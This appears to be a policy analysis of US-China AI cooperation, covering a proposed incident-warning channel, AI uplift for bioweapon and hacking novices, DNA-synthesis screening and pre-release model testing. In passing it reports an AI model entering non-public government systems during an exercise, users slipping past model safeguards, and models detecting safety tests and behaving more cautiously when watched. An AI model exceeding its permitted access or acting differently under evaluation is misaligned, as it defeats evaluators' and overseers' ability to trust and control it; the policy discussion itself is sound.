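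In his November speech in New York, Bessent said the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported. According to EconoTimes, he wanted either government to be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving "its" models. Read literally, that would mean Washington warns Beijing if an American model escapes its developer's control. It is less clear which government should give the warning if criminals use a Chinese model against an American target, since Washington would probably notice first.

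The governments have not defined "incident" or published who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

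### The lines between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the following year. It used a pair of teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages leave less room for mistranslation and give leaders time to think. According to War on the Rocks, the two countries used it dozens of times, and in 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises".

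One early use of the hotline between Washington and Moscow closely resembles an AI incident warning. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw American warplanes heading for the war zone might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

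The hotline did not guarantee honest answers. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the line, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter publicly called the answer misleading.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, to handle routine messages. Their staff work around the clock, mostly sending notices that arms treaties require, for example about missile launches and inspections. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and 2023. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches.

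Washington and Moscow agreed in 2013 to use the centers for warnings about cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to tell Russia to stop interfering in the American election, which was an accusation rather than a warning about an accident. The episode suggests that a government in a crisis will use any channel it has, even for a purpose its designers did not intend.

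### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a secure telephone hotline between their presidents in April 1998. It failed its first serious test a year later, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and Beijing did not take Washington's calls. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the hotline also went unanswered in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot.

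The defence ministries added their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Calls require 48 hours' notice, so it is of little use in a fast-moving crisis. Karson and Koh write that China left it unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again during the 2023 balloon incident.

On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry declined, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. People often describe this as another unanswered call, but China received the request and refused it, so better equipment would not have helped.

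China used silence as a protest again in November 2024. Its defence minister declined to meet Austin days after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the first breakdown in those talks in a year, according to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. Some Chinese strategists also object to crisis lines on principle, comparing them to seat belts for a speeding driver. They argue that making crises safer might encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer.

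At the September 2026 summit, the two countries promised to improve this record. Besides the incident channel, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. According to the Chinese list of outcomes, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

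American and Chinese officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American side said they had discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson described an in-depth exchange on avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Neither account mentions AI. By mid-November, disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the memorandum on preventing military incidents, according to South China Morning Post sources cited in Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

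### A disguised attack on a power grid

Suppose a criminal gang wants a ransom from American electricity companies. It downloads an open Chinese AI model, strips out the safeguards and uses it to run several hundred agents through hacked servers in Chongqing. At 2 a.m. Washington time one January, the agents disconnect substations in three states, and 4 million people lose power. The gang has left comments in Chinese in the code so that investigators will blame Beijing.

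The disguise is plausible because American agencies said in 2024 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had broken into the networks of American infrastructure companies, which Beijing denied. A gang could also attack a Chinese power grid through servers in Virginia, and Beijing would then make the accusation and Washington would deny it.

If the channel carried every fault, duty officers would soon stop reading the alerts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has thousands of entries, according to Lawfare. Karson and Koh would limit alerts to sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and "an urgent large-scale response" is needed, a threshold the blackout clearly meets.

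But an incident can cause a dangerous misunderstanding without causing physical damage. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, nobody would have been hurt, but Beijing could reasonably have suspected espionage. The threshold should also cover any incident that the other government might mistake for a deliberate act.

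Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels and keep arguments about blame out of this one. That makes sense when the attacker is known. In the blackout, however, Washington would first guess that China was responsible, and the rule could stop it from using the channel just when a quick question might correct the mistake. It would be better to accept any incident where it is still unclear who was responsible, and to ask only for facts.

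Someone in each government has to decide when an incident meets the threshold for a warning. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department handle warnings for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could do the same for China. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes usually disrupt military contacts first.

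The people at each end of the channel should have matching expertise. At Geneva in 2024 the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. During the blackout, an American engineer asking about server logs would get no useful answer from a diplomat who didn't know what they were. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington pairs a State Department director with a military deputy. An AI version could pair a diplomat with an engineer, and both should be able to send a first warning without waiting for a minister.

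**Authentication.** The gang might also send a fake warning or reply. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, so a familiar voice on the telephone is weak evidence of who is calling. Written messages with a digital signature are safer. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the message.

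Officials could exchange the public keys in person and run the line on equipment cut off from the internet, which the agents may already have penetrated. The embassy could confirm the first message by another route. A similar arrangement worked for the 1963 hotline. Each country made its own code tapes and delivered copies through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret coding methods. A signed message could still be false, because the signature only shows who sent it.

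The first message should be short enough to write in ten minutes. In this case, the Americans would give the time and place of the blackout, report that AI agents appeared to be involved and that the attack was continuing, and list the addresses of the Chongqing servers. They would state how sure they were of each point and ask Beijing to disconnect the servers and preserve their records. They would leave out how the agents got in, because somebody could use the same weakness again, and would not assign blame.

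**Time limits.** Fixed deadlines would help because a late answer looks suspicious. The ones below are only an illustration.

| Washington time | Step | In the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 a.m. | An official decides that the event meets the threshold | Engineers trace the commands to Chongqing |
| 3:00 a.m. | First warning, within 20 minutes | Washington sends the server addresses |
| 3:15 a.m. | Receipt, within 15 minutes | Beijing confirms that a named officer has the message |
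| 5:00 a.m. | First reply, within two hours | Beijing cuts off the servers and sends their records |
| 9:00 a.m. | Updates every four hours | Both sides trace the gang to a third country |

**Reply.** A bare denial would achieve almost nothing, since Beijing would deny the attack whether or not it had ordered it. Records that the Americans can check are another matter. Suppose that at 3 a.m. analysts in Washington see a 60% chance that the Chinese state is responsible. They think an innocent Beijing would send genuine, useful records 80% of the time, and a guilty one only 10% of the time. If such records arrive, the chance that Beijing is guilty falls to

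(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 16%.

If no records arrive, the suspicion rises to 87%. Silence could therefore be very damaging for an innocent government. It would be less damaging if Beijing usually ignored such calls. If an innocent Beijing sent records only 30% of the time, silence would raise the suspicion only to 66%, but the line would then do little to calm anyone.

The Americans could check the records against their own data on the attack. If the times matched and the commands had reached Chongqing from a server in another country, the Americans could ask that country's police to seize it. Beijing would have to share enough detail for this to work, and it might not want to if the same servers held unrelated secrets.

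After an incident, both sides could review what they had known and when. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body through which the two countries would hold such reviews, agree on definitions and share routine information. They model it partly on the two countries' regular talks about military safety at sea, and argue that such contacts last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

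Regular use would also show whether warnings reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour. Testing the AI channel weekly, and occasionally rehearsing a full incident, would take little effort and would show early whether one side had stopped answering.

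### Reasons to keep quiet, and reasons to doubt a warning

A warning can expose a weakness. Reporting the blackout would confirm to Chinese military planners that AI agents could get into the US grid. That would do little harm, because a blackout affecting 4 million people is hard to hide and the message leaves out how the agents got in. A theft of model weights is a harder case. If nobody outside the company knows about it, a government may prefer to investigate quietly, even though the thieves could soon use the model against the other country. A voluntary channel can't do much about such secrecy, but it could at least allow a partial warning, such as "expect more capable attacks on banks this week", without revealing what the thieves took.

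Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, name mistrust as a challenge for the proposed alert system. A government may suspect that a warning is a trick to make it shut down useful systems, or a cover story for an attack. Beijing could, for instance, report that criminals had stolen a hacking model, and then carry out an attack with that model.

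The best protection against false warnings is that nobody has to obey them. The receiver can check the facts, take easy precautions first and remain suspicious of the sender. A government that lied would also be unable to rely on the line the next time it needed to be believed. That is a weak deterrent if the lie could win a war, but most incidents will be far less important. Either side should also be able to correct an honest mistake by withdrawing its warning without embarrassment.

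China might also treat the channel as a favour and demand something in return for keeping it open. Karson and Koh answer that neither government can gain by threatening to close the channel if both think they need it. They see signs that both do in Washington's tighter oversight of frontier models and in Xi's calls for systems to warn of technological risks. Their argument is persuasive about setting up the channel, but less so about keeping it open during a quarrel over Taiwan, because Beijing has repeatedly given up useful contacts during such quarrels to make a point.

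### What companies tell their own governments

Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Companies run the models, the servers and most of the American grid, so they may see an incident days before any official does. They also have reasons not to report it, including the risk of lawsuits and a fall in their share price.

American rules for reporting AI incidents are uneven. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. These reports go to state officials, who then have to pass them to Washington. California's definition is narrow, since the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.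 A 2022 federal law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the blackout would end well before that deadline.

China's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have four. A 2023 regulation also requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to report users who break the law with it. Karson and Koh add that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. However, the reporting rules mainly concern networks and illegal content, so it's unclear whether a developer would have to report a model that behaved dangerously in a laboratory. Local officials and companies may also hesitate to send bad news to Beijing.

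The blackout shows why requiring only AI developers to report incidents would not be enough. The gang ran a downloaded model on hacked servers, so the model's developer would have seen nothing. The servers' owner might have noticed strange traffic, and the electricity companies would have known that something was disconnecting their substations. If the gang had rented access to a closed model instead, the developer could have spotted the gang's accounts before the attack. Each country would need prompt reports from all of these companies and someone at the national level to combine them.

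Karson and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would open the channel without waiting for reporting to improve. Even a government that knows very little can ask the other side a question or confirm that it has received one. In the meantime, each government could give its duty officers a list of people to call at night at the main developers, cloud companies and electricity firms.

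## Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals

The United States and China both want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as MacCarthy and Schonander noted. In the June study from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao singled out cyberattacks and biology, and described a fear that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that once required an advanced state laboratory.

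The United States and China have a stronger shared interest in preventing biological attacks that use AI than in preventing hacking, since an epidemic would threaten both countries, while a gang that robs only American banks does China little direct harm. But hacking has more evidence of actual harm, because criminals have already used AI to break into computers, whereas most of the public evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments with volunteers.

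### What AI adds in a laboratory

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks to measure how much AI would help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without instructions or a teacher.

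Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

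The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Its main result is consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

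AI made a much bigger difference when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four collections with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had no AI.

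The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, which suggests that more skilful users could get better results from them. About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two studies are compatible if AI now gives novices much of the knowledge they lack but not the manual skill. That is only partly reassuring, because a terrorist group could recruit someone with laboratory training, and neither study tested such people. Both studies used models from 2025, and today's are far more capable. In June 2026, GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* described the evidence on present threats as mixed but called for compulsory checks on DNA orders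 because the technology was changing quickly.

### What AI adds for hackers

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on hacking tasks of graded difficulty. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete tasks that usually need more than ten years' experience. These tests don't measure how much a model helps a particular criminal.

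Some criminals have benefited from AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The hacker threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic thought that such a campaign would previously have taken a team.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but had not created new kinds of attack, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

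Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen roughly eightfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

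The same abilities help defenders, though the two countries hardly share them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. It kept the model from the public and gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. The programme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None were Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander thought access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves but was politically impossible in Washington. Chinese users can still benefit when a software maker publishes a repair, if they install it before a criminal finds the flaw.

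### Why the weakest safeguard matters most

Chan argued in *AI risks from non-state actors* that common guidelines for releasing models would prevent safety arbitrage. He published the essay with replies from other members of the Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua run.

Suppose country A's models stop 95% of attempts to use them in an attack, and country B's stop 60%. Attackers can look for the weaker safeguards, so they use B's models and 40% of attempts get through, compared with 22.5% if they picked a country at random. The table shows how much each country could change that share by improving its safeguards.

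| Attempts that A's models stop | Attempts that B's models stop | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 90% | 10% |

Country A gains nothing by improving its already good safeguards, and would do more for its own safety by helping B improve its safeguards. But B may not want to pay for the improvement alone. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and each successful one does 1 unit of damage, split evenly between the countries. If B's safeguards stop 90% of attempts instead of 60%, that prevents 30 units of damage, 15 in each country. If the improvement costs B 20 units, B loses 5 by acting alone, although the two countries together gain 10. If A contributes 8 of the 20, A gains 7 and B gains 3.

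The United States could contribute a better method for spotting dangerous requests, or a list of test questions, instead of money. Either might also help Chinese companies compete, and Washington could decide that this disadvantage outweighed the benefit of preventing attacks.

Once B has caught up, attackers may turn to a third country. This was the main reservation of Zheng Lefeng, a member of the Chinese delegation. Zheng agreed with Chan that the two countries should cooperate but thought a deal between them would not be enough. Zheng considered AI too cheap and widespread to be controlled like nuclear materials, and suggested that the two countries first agree on a short list of forbidden uses and then take that list to the United Nations.

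Zheng has a point, but the United States and China make most of the world's best models, so they can still achieve a good deal without other countries. If the best model from anywhere else is a year behind, an attacker who has to use it gets only as much help as the leading models offered a year earlier. The benefit of this delay shrinks over time, and it does not apply to models that anyone can already download.

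### How the two countries might begin

Chan's other proposal for prevention was to share information about people who try to misuse AI, which could reveal patterns that neither country would notice alone. For example, a gang might use an American model to write fraudulent emails and a Chinese model to write the software behind them. Each company would see only half of the scheme, which might not look serious enough to investigate.

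Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, thought cooperation was feasible under three conditions. It should deal with specific dangers, such as intrusions into health care networks or help with designing pathogens, and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small, separate steps. Qi suggested starting with parallel safeguards on what models reveal about chemistry and biology, limited exchanges between regulators, and joint discussions of hypothetical crises. Finally, cooperation should not hold back lawful uses of AI, particularly in developing countries.

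The last condition could cause disputes, because almost any safeguard blocks some legitimate work, and a government that disliked a proposal could always object that it would harm development. This is another reason to start with narrow measures such as DNA screening, which inconvenience few people.

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar at Brookings, supported Chan's proposals but doubted they would be enough. Biological laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear sites, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He also thought prevention was likely to work only if the major powers stopped using advanced technology against each other, and he urged China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. That could take decades, but O'Hanlon also recommended checks on who can order synthetic DNA, which don't depend on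 a settlement over Taiwan.

### Checking an order for DNA

A scientist who needs a particular piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company that makes the molecule and mails it back. The company can therefore stop a dangerous order no matter which AI model the customer used, if any.

The company first uses software to compare the sequence with genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Specialists call a match a *sequence of concern*. Most matches are innocent, because vaccine researchers need such material and some harmless organisms carry similar genes.

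Next the company checks the customer. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, found that guidance from 2024 and 2025 agreed on the main points. Under that guidance, companies should confirm every customer's identity and check that anyone who orders a sequence of concern is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose. They should also check resellers and other intermediaries. Carter and colleagues added that companies still lacked clear advice on how much checking was enough.

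Screening depends mostly on this second check. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, one of them from a terrorist, and the software flags that order along with 999 from innocent customers. Refusing all 1,000 would lose the company business and hold up medical research, while approving them all would let the terrorist's order through.

If the doubts remain, the company refuses the order and, where appropriate, reports it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes the usual division of labour, in which companies detect and refuse suspicious orders and governments investigate the people behind them. A customer who was refused but not reported could try another company.

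### A gap in either country's rules

The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

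The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified software has approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Scientists who break the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against their whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

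*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had too little time and no guaranteed funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that the policy did not cover machines already in use, and that scientists had other ways to alter DNA. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any epidemic, natural or deliberate.

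Before the November policy, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that China had no compulsory national system for screening orders. Two of the largest Chinese-linked suppliers, BGI and GenScript, screen voluntarily as members of an international industry group. China also restricts exports of certain pathogens and their genetic material. More than 50 countries have such laws, and screening has long helped companies comply with them, but they apply only to shipments abroad. Asia CHS's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) lists coordination between ministries among the areas China still needs to improve.

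| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory screening | For buyers with federal life-science funding, fully from October 2027 | None nationally |
| Voluntary screening | Many large suppliers | BGI and GenScript, among others |
| Main gap | Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals | Customers of any supplier that doesn't screen |

The gap in American DNA screening is large. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers can skip the checks and undercut competitors that pay for them. Someone in China who wanted dangerous DNA could look for a small American supplier like this, and strict Chinese rules would stop the delivery only if customs officers happened to find the parcel.

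A Chinese supplier that doesn't screen could sell to a customer in China, in a third country or in a private American laboratory. A resulting outbreak could reach Chicago even if every American supplier followed the rules. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) noted in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

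American law could close part of the Chinese gap without an agreement. One bill in Congress would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, so Chinese exporters would have to comply. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thought access to the American market might spread screening around the world more effectively than diplomacy. But neither would affect a company in Shenzhen that sells only within China, so Beijing would have to pass its own rule to cover such companies.

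DNA screening is a good subject for parallel action because compulsory screening would make each country safer even if the other did nothing, and safer still if both required it. The two governments could then send harmless test orders to their own suppliers and compare how many got through, without exchanging customer lists. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has argued that biosecurity should be high on the agenda for the two countries' talks on AI.

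### Uranium, fentanyl and fraud

The two countries have worked together before to keep dangerous materials from terrorists. China had built small research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria that each ran on about a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. American and Chinese scientists developed a replacement fuel that would be useless for a bomb, and tested it first in a similar reactor near Beijing. The two countries then worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency and other governments to replace the fuel in Ghana in 2017 and in Nigeria in 2018, and the old uranium went back to China.

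A bomb needs far more than a kilogram of uranium, so neither reactor could have armed a terrorist group by itself. But Nigeria's reactor was in the north, where jihadist groups were active. The United States and China finished removing the uranium there during a trade war. They had a single object to remove, everyone could see when it was gone, and neither country lost anything it valued. AI models are much harder to collect, but the case is encouraging for cooperation on physical barriers such as DNA screening.

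Cooperation against narcotics has also produced results, but it has been less reliable. In May 2019, after American pressure, China began controlling all drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, as a class. Traffickers had avoided the law by slightly changing the molecule. Later that year, a Chinese court convicted nine people of smuggling fentanyl to the United States, in a case that began with an American tip. Direct shipments from China fell sharply.

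The traffickers adapted by sending the ingredients to Mexico, where cartels made the drug. This suggests that a ban on the most obvious misuse of AI would push criminals towards the next easiest method. In August 2022 Beijing suspended cooperation on narcotics to protest against Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and resumed it only after Xi met Biden in November 2023. A similar break would give criminals who misused AI more than a year in which the two countries' police barely spoke.

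When the United States and China pursue the same criminals separately, one country's crackdown may shift the crime to the other. Telecom fraud gangs in Southeast Asia, many run by Chinese nationals, cheat victims in both countries by telephone and online. Chinese police have brought home more than 50,000 suspects from northern Myanmar alone, but a commission of the US Congress argued in 2025 that this campaign had encouraged the gangs to target Americans instead of Chinese.

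In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running fraud compounds that used forced labour. They also sought to confiscate bitcoin worth about $15 billion. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. By then, a Chinese state agency had claimed that American government hackers had already stolen the bitcoin before prosecutors sought to confiscate it. Both governments hurt the gang, but victims in one country may now have trouble getting evidence or money from the other.

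### Why sceptics expect little

Sceptics reply that neither government is neutral, because states use hackers and sometimes protect them. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of the Chinese company i-Soon with hacking for China's security and police ministries. They said i-Soon billed $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 targets, and that the model had done 80–90% of the work. Beijing denies supporting such attacks and accuses American intelligence agencies of hacking China. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said had hacked for the US National Security Agency.

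When the United States asks China for help tracing a hacker, the hacker might be a contractor for the Chinese government. Warning China about a software flaw could also backfire. Since 2021 China has required software makers to report newly discovered flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers suspect that its intelligence services use the reports to plan attacks.

An earlier promise doesn't inspire much confidence. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. FireEye, an American security company, saw a steep drop in intrusions by Chinese groups, but the drop had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

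The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement as a terrorist group. Its members were militant Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. In 2020 the United States removed the group from one of its lists, saying there was no credible evidence that it still existed, but China still considers it a serious threat. In 2022 the UN human rights office criticised Chinese counter-terrorism law for using terms so broad that officials could apply them to ordinary religious practice. American use of the label has also changed, and in 2025 the Trump administration began to designate drug cartels as terrorist organisations, although they mostly want money rather than political change.

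This disagreement could endanger people. Suppose an American company tells Beijing about a user who asked its model how to hide messages from Chinese police. The user might be planning a bombing or organising a peaceful protest. China has used international police channels against dissidents. At its request, Interpol circulated a notice for Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist who lived in Germany, and withdrew it only in 2018.

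Shared data can also reveal how the sender obtained it. If the United States passed on a terrorist cell's messages, China might work out that the Americans had an informant or had broken into a particular network. A list of blocked requests could also help the receiving government's hackers.

### What they could still do

These objections are strong against a general exchange of suspects' names but weaker against cooperation to prevent particular acts. The two countries don't need to agree on who is a terrorist to agree that no private person should make a biological weapon. In 2004 both voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The resolution avoids the argument over terrorism by covering anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

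That wording works less well for hackers, because a government can secretly authorise them. It also leaves out cyberattacks, so the two countries would have to write their own list of forbidden acts. They might start with ransom attacks on hospitals, since either government would gain little from protecting the attackers and would be embarrassed to try.

The two governments can protect informants and dissidents by sharing methods instead of names. In a notice, American officials might describe how somebody forged a real university's papers to order restricted DNA. Chinese suppliers could then look out for similar papers without learning who the customer was or how American investigators had found out. AI companies could hold back a description of a blocked request until they had changed their filters, so that a hostile reader would learn less from it. If Beijing wanted a name, it could make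 a separate legal request, and Washington could refuse if the suspect's real offence seemed to be political.

Police cooperation occasionally succeeds even where the two governments distrust each other most. The *Washington Post* reported that shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in 2015, Chinese police arrested several hackers whom American officials had identified, although it was unclear whether any would stand trial.

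## Testing models before release and the problem of open weights

Police and DNA suppliers try to stop people who already have a capable AI model. A developer can act earlier by testing, before release, how much a new model would help such people, and then adding safeguards or holding the model back. But many safeguards work only if the developer runs the model on its own servers, and China's leading developers usually publish their models' weights. The United States therefore has a strong interest in what those developers test for, and American officials have begun running their own tests of Chinese models.

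### From a threat to a decision

Testers begin with a threat specific enough to measure, such as an intruder who controls one computer in a company and wants to take over the whole network, rather than "hacking" in general. They build a task around that threat and try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a step specialists call *elicitation*. They then compare the result with a threshold fixed in advance, and the developer decides whether to release the model, strengthen its safeguards or wait.

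In July 2026 the British and American governments ran such a task on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 on average.

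With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Even a low rate can be dangerous, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a gang that attacks 20 similar networks has an 88% chance of taking over at least one. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so most real companies would be harder to attack.

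Testers who don't try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities will underrate it. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, it used a prompt supplied by the model's developer, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the same reason, CAISI switched off the outer filters on closed American models when it measured their abilities.

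CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the West Point military academy, stressed that a model may have dangerous knowledge and still refuse to share it with a terrorist. It found no plans for systematic tests of how leading models respond to people who ask for help with an attack.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. A model that detected a test could act more cautiously than it would with a real user.

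### Who does the testing

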